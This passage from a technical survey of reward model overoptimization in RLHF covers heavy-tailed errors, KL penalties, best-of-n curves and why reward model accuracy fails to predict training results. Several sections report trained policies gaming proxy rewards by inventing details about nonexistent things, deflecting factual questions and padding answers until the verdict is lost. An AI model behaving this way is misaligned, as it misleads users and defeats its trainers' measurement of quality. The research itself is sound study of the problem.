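With normal errors, an extreme score is strong evidence of real quality. With Laplace errors, whose probability falls exponentially, the evidence stops getting stronger as the score rises. Student-t errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than any exponential. A very high score is then almost no evidence of quality, because a bad response is nearly as likely as a good one to get that score through a huge error.

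Gui and colleagues prove the corresponding results for bounded gold rewards and independent errors. As n grows, average gold reward approaches its maximum under normal errors, levels off under Laplace errors, and returns to its starting value under Student-t errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate an exact plateau for gold rewards uniform between 0 and 1 and exponential errors with mean 0.5. Average gold reward reaches 0.66 when selection keeps the top 43% of scores, and it stays there under stricter selection. They call a plateau weak Goodhart and a decline strong Goodhart.

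In simulations with n up to 512, Gui and colleagues found that gold reward declined at all six correlations they tested when errors had a Student-t distribution with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom. A higher correlation made the decline smaller and changed where it occurred, but didn't remove it. With 30 degrees of freedom, gold reward was still rising at n = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall. Gold reward can therefore rise throughout an experiment even when the errors are heavy-tailed.

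### Why a KL penalty can fail

A KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy where the proxy is accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that the penalty can fail to do this when the proxy's error is heavy-tailed. For any target proxy reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit. If gold reward is light-tailed, that policy's gold reward approaches a value no higher than the starting policy's as the limit shrinks.

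The proof uses a policy that rarely departs from the starting policy. Suppose the starting policy produces an error above $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. A new policy can raise average proxy reward by at least 1 by producing errors above 1,000 in one response out of 1,000. The starting policy does this once in a billion responses, but the KL divergence between the two policies is only 0.013 nats because the other 999 responses stay the same. Producing errors above a million once in a million responses gives the same gain with a KL divergence of 0.00003 nats. If the probability were $e^{-t}$, the same construction would require a KL divergence of about 1 nat, however large the errors were.

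On a pressure curve, this failure would appear as a steep rise in proxy reward at very low KL while gold reward stays near its starting value. The mean proxy score would also rise much more than the median. The theorem doesn't show that training would find such a policy. Capping the proxy score also rules out unlimited gains in proxy reward. If errors are light-tailed and independent of gold reward, the paper proves that weakening the penalty can raise gold reward without limit, provided gold reward is unbounded.

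Tests in 2024 found little sign of heavy tails. When *Catastrophic Goodhart* scored 16,000 Llama responses with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, the scores looked roughly normal. A search for high-scoring strings of tokens found only extremely improbable ones. Producing the best of them 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13 nats and raised average proxy reward by about 0.02. More recently, Gui and colleagues tested 13 learned reward models on five tasks with verifiable answers. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of responses by proxy score were at least as good as average, and the six exceptions were all in code generation. But each prompt had only 32 responses, so the data cannot rule out rarer errors.

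### Errors that depend on quality

Light tails keep gold reward from falling only if the reward model's error is independent of quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests that dependence between the two explains why gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, even though open reward models appear light-tailed. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) later formalized Goodhart's law without assuming independence.

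Normally distributed noise can make gold reward fall if bad responses get noisier scores than good ones. Suppose 90% of responses are good, with a gold score of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.5. The other 10% are bad, with a gold score of 0 and a noise standard deviation of 1.5.

| Proxy score above | Share of responses that pass | Good responses among them |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 90% |
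| 1 | 48% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 16% | 90% |
| 2 | 3% | 69% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 1% |

Mild selection raises gold reward because good responses score higher on average, but strict selection lowers it because only the noisier group reaches the highest scores. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that if the noise is normal but its variance depends on gold reward, best-of-n converges to the gold level with the largest variance, even when that level is below average. Gold reward can therefore end below its starting value, which cannot happen in the limit if the noise is heavy-tailed but independent of gold reward.

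The code-generation failures show that gold reward can fall with real reward models, although the study doesn't identify the cause. With Eurus-RM-7B, the share of correct programs peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower at n = 32. With three other reward models, any selection made the programs worse.

### Leaving the training distribution

Policy shift can also make gold reward level off or fall. A feature that predicted quality in the proxy's training data may stop helping, or begin to hurt, outside the range that data covered, and the proxy can keep rewarding it while gold reward falls. Gao and colleagues therefore interpret the smaller $\beta$ of larger proxies as better robustness. They inferred this mechanism from the fall in gold reward and didn't isolate it, so errors that depend on quality could also explain part of their curves.

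In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B against a proxy they wrote by hand, which scored legal answers on citations, legal jargon and length. They limited answers to 256 tokens, but the proxy kept rewarding length up to about 308 words, which don't fit within that limit. Average length rose from 107 to 193 words, and most answers hit the limit before giving the required yes-or-no verdict. The share with a properly formatted verdict fell from 90% to 11%, and overall accuracy fell from 50% to 7%. When the trained model did give a verdict, it was right 66% of the time, though on only about 35 questions, so the collapse was probably not mainly a loss of legal ability.

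A gold measure that treats a missing answer as neutral can make a collapse in accuracy look like a plateau. During training, Sahoo and Shenk also tracked a score of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, which stayed close to zero throughout. On the test questions, the same score works out at about 0.10 before training and 0.03 afterwards, while accuracy fell by 43 percentage points.

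Unfamiliar input to the reward model can make gold reward fall even when the responses don't change. Gui and colleagues scored the same 128,000 mathematics answers with and without the questions. With a Tulu 3 reward model, removing the questions moved the accuracy peak from n = 64 to n = 4, and accuracy then fell 6 points by n = 256. Masking the questions but keeping the usual chat format produced no clear decline, so the change in format probably contributed. A Skywork reward model showed no decline in either case.

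An experimenter can look for this mechanism by plotting length, formatting and other features alongside gold reward. If gold reward starts to fall when one of these features moves outside its range in the proxy's training data, that suggests extrapolation. A stronger test is to edit the feature back to normal and rescore the response, as Wang and colleagues did with formatting.

### One proxy error under three kinds of optimization

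The damage an error does also depends on how the optimizer can reach it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) shows this in a model with five possible outputs, which is small enough to calculate exactly.

| Output | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.160 | 0.035 | 0.005 |
| Gold reward | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
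| Proxy A | 0 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Proxy B | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, d and e. Proxy B overrates output a, which is worthless and makes up half of all outputs. The starting gold reward is 0.31.

Wahi compares three methods. Distribution optimization is exponential tilting, with a penalty strength as low as 0.05. Selection is best-of-n with n up to 4,096. Bounded prompting can only raise or lower the probability of outputs according to one fixed feature, up to a set limit. It stands in for a prompt of limited length, though Wahi doesn't claim that real prompts behave this way.

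| Method | Proxy A, highest gold | Proxy A, final gold | Proxy B, final gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution optimization | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Selection | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Bounded prompting | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

Selection with proxy A produces the familiar rise and fall in gold reward. At n = 8, the chosen output is usually c, the best one, and gold reward peaks at 0.68. At n = 64, d is chosen 65% of the time and gold reward falls to 0.35. At n = 256, e is chosen 72% of the time and gold reward is 0.18. Bounded prompting largely avoids this decline because it cannot concentrate entirely on e.

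With proxy B, the restriction gives almost no protection because the overrated output is already common. Selection lowers gold reward immediately, to 0.18 at n = 2. Gold reward therefore declines earlier when the proxy's error is in outputs the starting policy often produces than when it is in rare ones. The final values depend on where Wahi stopped each method, so they can't be used to rank the methods in general.

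KL divergence cannot predict the damage either. In another of Wahi's examples, three outputs are equally likely and all worthless, but the proxy gives one of them a score of 1. Moving the policy 0.280 nats away from that output reduces the gap between proxy and gold reward from 0.33 to 0.15, while moving it only 0.013 nats towards that output raises the gap to 0.40.

### What policies learned from two accuracy-matched proxies

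In an October 2026 study, Wang and colleagues trained language models with reinforcement learning, using accuracy-matched proxies and two gold models. The capture index ended between 0.41 and 0.66. Gold reward levelled off and ended no more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak.

In one run with a Qwen policy and the Qwen proxy, gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat. The capture index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600. Pure noise would have kept the index roughly constant, so the policy must have been finding errors in the proxy that favoured particular behaviours. The team attributes the plateau to the KL penalty, and this explanation fits the larger drop in gold reward in their run with a weaker penalty.

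They looked for some of those behaviours by asking the policies 300 factual questions and 300 questions about studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist.

| Policy | Proxy | Final capture index | Invented details about nonexistent things | Left factual questions unanswered | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | – | – | 83% | 10% | 41% |
| Llama, before training | – | – | 95% | 21% | 35% |
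| Qwen | Qwen | 0.41 | 97% | 10% | 35% |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.61 | 100% | 10% | 30% |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.43 | 17% | 67% | 21% |
| Llama | Llama | 0.66 | 30% | 98% | 2% |

On responses from the untrained policies, the Qwen proxy scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations higher than honest uncertainty, while gold scored them 0.80 to 1.12 lower. Policies trained against the Qwen proxy invented details in 97% to 100% of the probes, but the starting rates were already high, so training added only 14 percentage points for Qwen policies and 5 for Llama policies. The Llama proxy caused a larger change. Policies trained against it left 67% to 98% of factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead.

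Not every proxy error grew. Gold scored answers that went along with a user's wrong suggestion much lower, while neither proxy penalized them. But neither proxy consistently rewarded these answers, and they did not become clearly more common. This agrees with *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which shows that under exponential tilting, a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it correlates positively with the weight $e^{r/\beta}$ among the starting policy's responses. Optimization therefore does not amplify an error that has no effect on the proxy's ranking.

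These results come from one Qwen proxy and one Llama proxy, each used with three policy seeds. They show that two proxies with the same accuracy can push policies in opposite directions, but not that all Qwen proxies reward invention or that all Llama proxies reward deflection. The gold plateau came from ordinary prompts, which rarely ask about things that don't exist, so it gave little warning of either behaviour.

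### Noise and extreme errors in an adapted proxy

An adaptation method that removes noise raises the slope of the gold curve. In the earlier example with equal variances, halving the noise variance raises the correlation from 0.71 to 0.82 and the gold gain at n = 256 from 2.00 to 2.31. If independent, normally distributed noise were the only problem, this advantage would keep growing with n.

Now suppose that one response in 1,000 is of a type that the proxy always scores above all others, even though its gold reward is one standard deviation below average. Best-of-n picks such a response with probability $1 - 0.999^n$, which is 2% at n = 16, 23% at n = 256 and 63% at n = 1,000.

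| Proxy | Gold gain, n = 16 | n = 256 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only, without the overrated type | 1.25 | 2.00 | 2.29 |
| Source-only, with it | 1.21 | 1.32 | 0.21 |
| Adapted, without it | 1.44 | 2.31 | 2.65 |
| Adapted, with it | 1.40 | 1.56 | 0.34 |

If both proxies overrate these responses, the adapted proxy stays ahead, but most of the gold gain from optimization is lost by n = 1,000. If adaptation introduced the error, for example through pseudo-labels that favour one model's style, the adapted proxy leads by 0.15 at n = 16 but trails by 0.44 at n = 256.

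Unlabelled target responses usually come from the starting policy, so they contain few of the extreme responses that heavy optimization would find. Adaptation may therefore reduce ordinary noise without correcting the worst errors. These errors would have little effect on best-of-256 results, because a bound by Gui and colleagues implies that an error confined to the top 0.01% of proxy scores can change the gold reward of best-of-256 by at most 2.5% of the range.

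## Why held-out accuracy does not predict the curve

The outcome of heavy optimization depends mostly on the few responses the proxy scores highest. Held-out accuracy counts every pair equally, whether the responses are poor or excellent and whether they are nearly tied or far apart in quality. Accuracy also depends on where the pairs come from. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that reinforcement learning applies a reward model only to the training prompts and to responses from the current policy. Benchmarks usually contain other prompts and other models' responses.

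### Accuracy as one point on the curve

When the held-out pairs come from the starting policy, accuracy is closely tied to the start of the best-of-n curve. In best-of-2, the winner's gold score is the pair's average plus half the gold gap if the proxy ranks the pair correctly, and minus half the gap if it doesn't. The average gain is therefore

$$G_2 - G_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|\Delta g|\,(2a_w - 1),$$

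where $|\Delta g|$ is the gold gap and $a_w$ is the accuracy when each pair counts in proportion to its gap. Weighted accuracy fixes gold reward at n = 2, about 0.19 nats from the starting policy. It doesn't fix gold reward at any larger n.

Suppose, for example, that a policy writes ten responses to a prompt equally often, with gold scores from 1 to 10. Two proxies each put nine of them in the right order and misplace the tenth. The underrating proxy ranks the best response last, and the overrating proxy ranks the worst response first. Each gets 9 of the 45 pairs wrong, so both have an accuracy of 80%. Both also have a weighted accuracy of 73%.

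| n | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward, underrating proxy | 5.50 | 6.25 | 7.47 | 8.32 | 8.78 | 9.00 |
| Gold reward, overrating proxy | 5.50 | 6.25 | 6.03 | 4.63 | 2.64 | 1.01 |

The curves match at n = 2 and diverge as n grows. Heavy selection with the underrating proxy ends up with the second-best response, which scores one point below the best, while heavy selection with the overrating proxy ends up with the worst response.

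Choosing different test pairs would separate the proxies, but it could also favour the wrong one. On pairs drawn from the five best responses by gold score, the underrating proxy is 60% accurate and the overrating proxy is 100% accurate. On pairs drawn from each proxy's own five highest-scored responses, the underrating proxy is 100% accurate and the overrating proxy is 60% accurate. The second set of pairs is more useful for predicting the curve because best-of-n also selects by proxy score.

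### What accuracy would predict if errors were only noise

If gold scores and errors are independent and normally distributed, accuracy does determine the whole best-of-n curve. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, wrote down the relation for this case and solved it numerically, but it also has a simple closed form. With accuracy $a$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between proxy and gold,

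$$a = \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}, \qquad \rho = \sin\!\big(\pi(a - \tfrac{1}{2})\big).$$

An accuracy of 75% corresponds to a correlation of 0.71, as in the earlier example with equal variances. Raising accuracy to 80% raises the correlation to 0.81 and the gold gain at n = 256 from 2.00 to 2.29 standard deviations. If two proxies have the same accuracy on the policy's responses but clearly different curves, simple noise can't fully explain the difference.

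Wen and colleagues found such differences. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served as the gold model with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they divided the gain in gold reward from optimizing against the proxy by the gain from optimizing against the gold model.

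Accuracy on RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models, had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this ratio under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO without a KL penalty. The team called the relationship weak because proxies with similar accuracy often gave quite different results. Under best-of-n, gold reward hardly fell for any proxy with one gold model but fell for nearly every proxy with another, although some of the accuracies were similar. The 90 combinations come from only ten models with the same base and the same kind of label noise, so proxies built differently might differ more.

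The best test pairs also depended on the optimizer. For best-of-n, accuracy predicted results best when the preferred response came from the middle of the gold ranking and the rejected one from lower down. For PPO, it did so when the preferred response ranked high and the rejected one ranked in the middle. Wen and colleagues attribute this to greater optimization pressure, because PPO moves the policy further towards responses with high gold scores. But pairs chosen by gold score can miss a bad response that the proxy ranks near the top, as the overrating proxy shows.

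Accuracy also predicted the outcome less well when it was measured on prompts from a different domain. For best-of-n on mathematics prompts, accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated with the outcome at 0.61, while accuracy on chat, code or safety prompts correlated at between 0.24 and 0.34. This is a reason not to use accuracy in one domain to predict results in another. Under PPO, however, the correlation was only 0.15 even when accuracy and outcome were both measured on mathematics prompts.

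### Better test pairs and their limits

Later work tested how much a better choice of pairs can help. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 ways of measuring accuracy with the best-of-n curves of 14 public reward models on 500 mathematics problems. Each curve used up to 1,024 answers per problem. The true reward was whether an answer was correct, so the result didn't depend on a gold model's mistakes.

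The team summarized each comparison of curves in one number. With $f$ the fitted curve for true reward, $g$ the fitted curve for proxy reward and $x$ the square root of KL divergence, the degree of overoptimization is

$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx},$$

where $k$ is the end of the measured range. It is zero when the two curves coincide. The table gives the share of the variation in $\gamma$ that accuracy explained for six of the designs, with a Mistral model as the policy. In designs with several answers, a reward model succeeds on a problem only if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one.

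| Correct answers | Wrong answers | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from GPT-4 before RLHF | 3% |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from GPT-4 before RLHF | 18% |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a random model | 82% |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three style variants of one answer | 21% |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three, from random models | 92% |
| Three, from random models | Three, from random models | 94% |

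RewardBench uses the first design for mathematics, pairing human solutions with a model's wrong answers. The human solutions averaged only 219 tokens because they skip steps, and the wrong answers were much longer. A reward model could therefore pick the right answer by its length or style without checking the mathematics. Rewriting the solutions and drawing wrong answers from many models removed most of these clues.

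Comparing one answer with several others also makes the test more like best-of-n. To rank a correct answer above nine wrong ones, a reward model must not overrate any of the nine, much as in best-of-10. A test with only one wrong answer would often leave out the one that the model overrates.

The design that matched $\gamma$ most closely explained nearly 90% of the variation in $\gamma$ but only 74% of the variation in PPO performance, while another design explained over 83% of the variation in PPO performance. With 16 designs and only 14 reward models, some of the best figures are probably partly due to luck. The team's design had a less clear advantage on safety prompts, where it didn't explain a significant share of the variation in best-of-n results.

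*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger comparison, found that benchmark scores were strongly linked to performance under best-of-n but only weakly under reinforcement learning. On most of the benchmark's prompts, a reward model had to pick the one correct response out of four. Across 113 reward models, the score had a correlation of 0.87 with average best-of-16 performance on seven tasks. When the team ran PPO with 17 reward models, the score helped to identify the weakest ones, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies.

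Some high-scoring reward models did much worse under PPO. This happened when the reward model came from a different line of models than the policy, or when its training prompts differed from the prompts used for PPO. The second case resembles using a reward model in a new domain without adapting it. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each run, so their results show how high performance rose but not whether it later fell.

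The correlation of 0.87 is weak evidence about close comparisons, because the 113 reward models ranged from poor to excellent and large differences in quality are easy to detect. An adapted proxy and a source-only proxy may differ by only a few points of accuracy, as Wu and Choudhury's did. When the gap is that small, differences in the kind of error can easily matter more than the difference in accuracy.

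### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Reinforcement learning depends on how far apart the scores are as well as on their order. Razin and colleagues study reward variance, the variance of a reward model's scores over the responses a policy writes to one prompt. Low variance means the reward model barely separates the responses the policy is likely to produce.

The effect is easiest to see in a simplified policy that has a separate adjustable parameter for each response. Without a KL penalty, and with very small updates, gold reward initially rises at the rate

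$$\frac{dG}{dt} = \sum_y \pi(y)^2\, A_p(y)\, A_g(y),$$

where $A_p(y)$ and $A_g(y)$ are the response's proxy and gold scores minus the policy's averages. If all the likely responses have nearly the same proxy score, every $A_p$ is close to zero and the policy hardly changes.

Suppose a policy writes three responses equally often, with gold scores of 0, 0.1 and 1. One proxy scores them 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, which is the correct order. Another scores them 0.1, 0 and 1, which misorders one of the three pairs. By the formula, gold reward rises about 12 times as fast under the less accurate proxy, because it scores the good response much higher than the two bad ones.

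Razin and colleagues prove more generally that, for language models, the time needed to raise average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power $-1/3$. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this lower bound tenfold. For the simplified policy, they prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong. In their experiments, training on a proxy with higher variance than the gold reward sometimes gave better results than training on the gold reward itself.

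Normalizing the scores removes much of this effect. In the three-response example, dividing each proxy's scores by their standard deviation shrinks the advantage from a factor of 12 to about 8%. But experimenters usually compute one standard deviation over all prompts, which includes differences between prompts that can't help the policy choose a response. If 90% of a proxy's variance lies between prompts, the typical spread within a prompt is only 0.32 after normalization. GRPO also normalizes scores within each group of responses, which should reduce the problem further, although Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions held for GRPO as well.

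The variance of a reward model's scores within a prompt depends on the policy as well as the reward model. The same reward model may separate one policy's responses clearly and another's hardly at all, so no benchmark can rank reward models for every policy. The size of this variance doesn't affect best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores. A proxy with a good best-of-n curve but slow progress in reinforcement learning may therefore have too little variance within prompts.

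### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (April 2026), Shang, Strauss and colleagues asked which individual errors slow or speed up the rise in gold reward. They analysed a policy trained on one prompt with exact gradients. In the simplest version, the parameter controlling the probability of a response $y$ grows at the rate $\pi(y)A_p(y)$, which is the response's current probability times the amount by which its proxy reward exceeds the policy's average. A response's probability therefore rises quickly only if the response is already common and scores above that average.

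Some errors are benign because they leave training almost unchanged. If the proxy gives a bad response the wrong score but still places it below the policy's average, the policy generally won't move towards that response. An error on a very rare response also has little effect, because the response's probability scales the error's influence. But the proof guarantees a negligible effect only below a probability that shrinks exponentially with training time, so a long run can still amplify an error that was harmless at first. Best-of-n can also find rare errors by drawing enough responses.

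An error is beneficial when it keeps the policy away from a common but mediocre response. Shang and colleagues illustrate this with a best response worth 1, a mediocre one worth 0.8 and others worth −1. Suppose the policy writes the best response 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20% of the time. With correct scores, the policy's average is −0.62, and the growth rates are

$$0.20 \times 1.42 = 0.284 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.01 \times 1.62 = 0.016$$

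for the mediocre and the best response. The mediocre response grows about 17 times as fast. Once the policy writes almost nothing else, the gradient becomes very small and training stalls. If the proxy wrongly scores the mediocre response −1, this trap disappears and the policy moves directly towards the best response. The team proves that the time saved can be arbitrarily large when the best response starts out rare enough.

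Errors can do harm in the familiar case where a bad response scores higher than the best one. A bad response with a middling proxy score can also do harm if it is common at the start. It may never become the policy's most likely response, but the policy can stall on it in the same way.

These results led Shang and colleagues to propose a harm-aware accuracy. Ordinary accuracy counts a pair as wrong whenever the rejected response scores higher than the preferred one. The harm-aware version does so only if the rejected response also scores at or above the policy's average proxy score. In the ten-response example, this raises the underrating proxy's accuracy from 80% to 89%, while the overrating proxy stays at 80%. The new measure needs its own chance baseline, because random scores would get about 62.5% of pairs right if the test responses resembled the policy's and their scores were symmetric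 around the average.

The team tested harm-aware accuracy, which accounts for the errors that theory considers harmless, by training four small language models with 13 reward models each. They used RLOO for training and a separate reward model as gold. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but it was still a poor guide. Its rank correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving more weight to pairs of likely responses didn't consistently help. The results were similar when the team measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts.

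### More accurate judges that trained worse policies

In the October 2026 experiment by Raychev and colleagues, the proxies with higher accuracy gave worse training results. The proxies judged pairs of stories, either by giving a verdict immediately (answer-only judges) or by writing out an analysis first (reasoning judges). The gold model was an answer-only judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes. It agreed with 79% of the votes on held-out pairs.

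Both kinds of judge learned from the gold model's verdicts on pairs of human-written stories, and the reasoning judges were more accurate at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The team then used the judges to train policies with online direct preference optimization. The policy writes two stories for each prompt, the judge picks between them twice, once in each order, and training makes the preferred story more likely relative to the other.

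Answer-only judges led to a higher peak in gold rating in seven of eight matched settings.

| Policy parameters | Judge parameters | Answer-only lead at peak (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | +135 | 49 to 241 |
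| 4 billion | 8 billion | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | +302 | 158 to 573 |

In a separate set of ratings that also included untrained judges, the policy trained by the 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge peaked at 961, while the one trained by the reasoning judge of the same size peaked at 803. Across the eight settings, policies trained by reasoning judges also declined more after their peak, losing an average of 130 Elo points by the end of training, compared with 60 for the others.

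Accuracy also did not predict which version of a single judge would train the best policy. One reasoning judge's accuracy rose from 59.7% to 79.2% after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the version from step 250 trained a better policy than the version from step 300.

The experiment doesn't show that reasoning itself caused the difference. The answer-only judges learned by imitating the gold verdicts, while the reasoning judges learned through GRPO, with a reward for reaching the right verdict. Before this training, the reasoning judge was better, with a policy peak of 542 compared with 476 for the answer-only judge. The answer-only gold model may also have shared preferences with the answer-only proxies. Each setting had only one policy run for each kind of judge.

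A check with another judge gave little support to the gold ranking. Raychev and colleagues had a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters compare the peak policies from two settings. It preferred the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 comparisons. In the setting with 4-billion-parameter judges, it did so in 17 of 40 (43%), while the gold ratings imply a win rate of about 69%. In the setting with 14-billion-parameter judges, it did so in 25 of 40 (63%), against about 82%. The advantage was therefore probably smaller than the gold ratings imply, and the sample is too small to show whether there was one at all. Stories could also be repetitive and still get high gold ratings. In the setting where policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the answer-only policy's peak opened with the same line.

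One possible explanation is that a reasoning judge can learn to reach correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by having Gemini 3 Pro compare each judge's reasons with a reference explanation. They trained the same policy with each of two public reasoning judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. The policy improved steadily with Qwen3-14B, but its performance collapsed with RRM-32B. On HelpSteer3, one of the benchmarks, 40% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts rested on the wrong reasons, compared with 59% of RRM-32B's.

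Training a judge only on its verdicts can make this worse. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons rose to 47%. Raychev and colleagues also rewarded their reasoning judges only for the verdict, so the same thing may have happened, but they didn't check the judges' reasons.

Lai and colleagues also tested a stricter score that requires both the right verdict and the right reasons. It correlated with average policy performance at 0.92 to 0.96 on the three benchmarks, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. These figures come from only a few judges, including the one that caused the collapse, and a single extreme case can produce a high correlation. The score also doesn't work for an ordinary reward model, which outputs a number without reasons.

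### Static measures to report beside a curve

No static measure has predicted reinforcement learning results reliably enough to replace a pressure curve. Several are still useful for choosing which proxies to test and for explaining the curves afterwards.

| Measure | Gold labels needed in the target domain | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on target pairs from the starting policy | Yes | Rejecting weak proxies and matching the rest |
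| Accuracy weighted by gold gap | Yes | Checking the start of the best-of-n curve |
| Accuracy among the proxy's highest-scored responses | Yes | Explaining a plateau or fall at large n |
| Harm-aware accuracy | Yes | Separating overrated bad responses from less harmful errors |
| Share of score variance within prompts | No | Explaining slow progress in reinforcement learning |

The third measure needs no extra gold scoring in the English-to-German design, because the best-of-n pool already has 256 scored responses per prompt. For each prompt, the experimenter can take the 16 responses with the highest proxy scores and compute accuracy on the 120 pairs among them. This accuracy will be lower than overall accuracy even for a good proxy, because selection weakens the correlation between proxy and gold. A value below 50% is a clear warning, because it means the proxy prefers the worse response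 in a pair more often than not.

An adapted proxy may have higher overall accuracy than the source-only proxy but lower accuracy among the responses it scores highest. That combination is a good reason to extend the best-of-n curve to larger n before starting reinforcement learning.

A developer without target labels can compute only the last measure in the target domain. They can compute the others on source pairs, but those pairs cover a different set of prompts.

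## Reward models adapted to a new distribution, tested by optimization

Testing how an adapted reward model behaves under optimization requires optimizing a policy against it, because high accuracy on target pairs doesn't show this. Only a few studies have done so. The most thorough one corrected for policy shift, the change in responses as a policy trains. Studies of domain shift mostly measured only accuracy or a single endpoint per run.

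### Why a reward model fitted to old responses stays wrong

Off-policy corrected reward modelling (Ackermann et al., 2025) retrains the reward model during policy training without collecting new comparisons. It is based on the observation that more labels on the starting policy's responses would not keep a reward model accurate.

Suppose the true reward rises with answer length up to 100 words and then falls, and the reward model can only learn a straight line. The starting policy writes answers of 20 to 80 words. The best-fitting line for these answers slopes upwards, no matter how many of them people compare, so the policy learns to write longer answers. Once all its answers are longer than 100 words, the best-fitting line would slope downwards, and the old line ranks every pair in the wrong order.

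In general, let $\theta^\circ$ be the reward model parameters with the lowest expected loss on the starting policy's responses, and $\theta^*$ those with the lowest expected loss on the current policy's responses. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi}(\theta^\circ) \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}_{\pi}(\theta^*),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\pi}$ is the loss on the current policy's responses. The two sides are usually equal only before the first update. Unlimited data from the starting policy leads to $\theta^\circ$, so the extra loss never disappears, and the policy updates computed from that reward model are generally wrong too.

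The argument holds only if the reward model is misspecified, meaning that it cannot represent the true reward exactly. With unlimited data, a model that could represent the true reward would learn it for every answer, because a language model gives every possible answer some probability and the data would therefore include long answers too.

### Importance weights and their error bound

The correction counts each original comparison in proportion to how much likelier the current policy is than the starting policy to have produced it:

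$$w(x, y^+, y^-) = \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)\,\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)\,\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}.$$

The full ratio also contains the probability of the prompt and the probability that people prefer $y^+$ to $y^-$. Both cancel because the method assumes that prompts and preferences stay the same, so it cannot correct for a new language or topic. The method also needs the starting policy's probability for every response in the data, so it doesn't work with comparisons of responses from unknown models.

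Ackermann and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the weighted reward model $\tilde\theta$ satisfies

$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi}(\tilde\theta) - \mathcal{L}_{\pi}(\theta^*) \;\le\; 4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N + W C\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of comparisons, $C$ is the largest possible loss on one comparison and $W$ is the largest possible weight. The term $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how easily the reward model can fit random noise, and it shrinks as $N$ grows. If $W$ is finite, the bound goes to zero as $N$ goes to infinity, which fixes the problem in the length example.

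The guarantee is often uninformative because $W$ is too large. The team's dataset had 278,496 comparisons. If rewards stay between −1 and 1, then $C$ is about 2.13, and at 95% confidence the second term is about $0.011W$. A reward model that gives every response the same score has a loss of 0.693, so the guarantee is useless once $W$ exceeds about 63. For pairs written by the current policy, the logarithm of the weight averages twice the KL divergence, so $W$ is at least $e^{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ and passes 63 at 2.1 nats. Policies trained with reinforcement learning often move tens of nats. In practice, a few enormous weights would dominate the loss, so the team had to shrink them drastically.

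### The algorithm and its gold-model results

Retraining the reward model after every policy update would take too long, so the method alternates between long stages:

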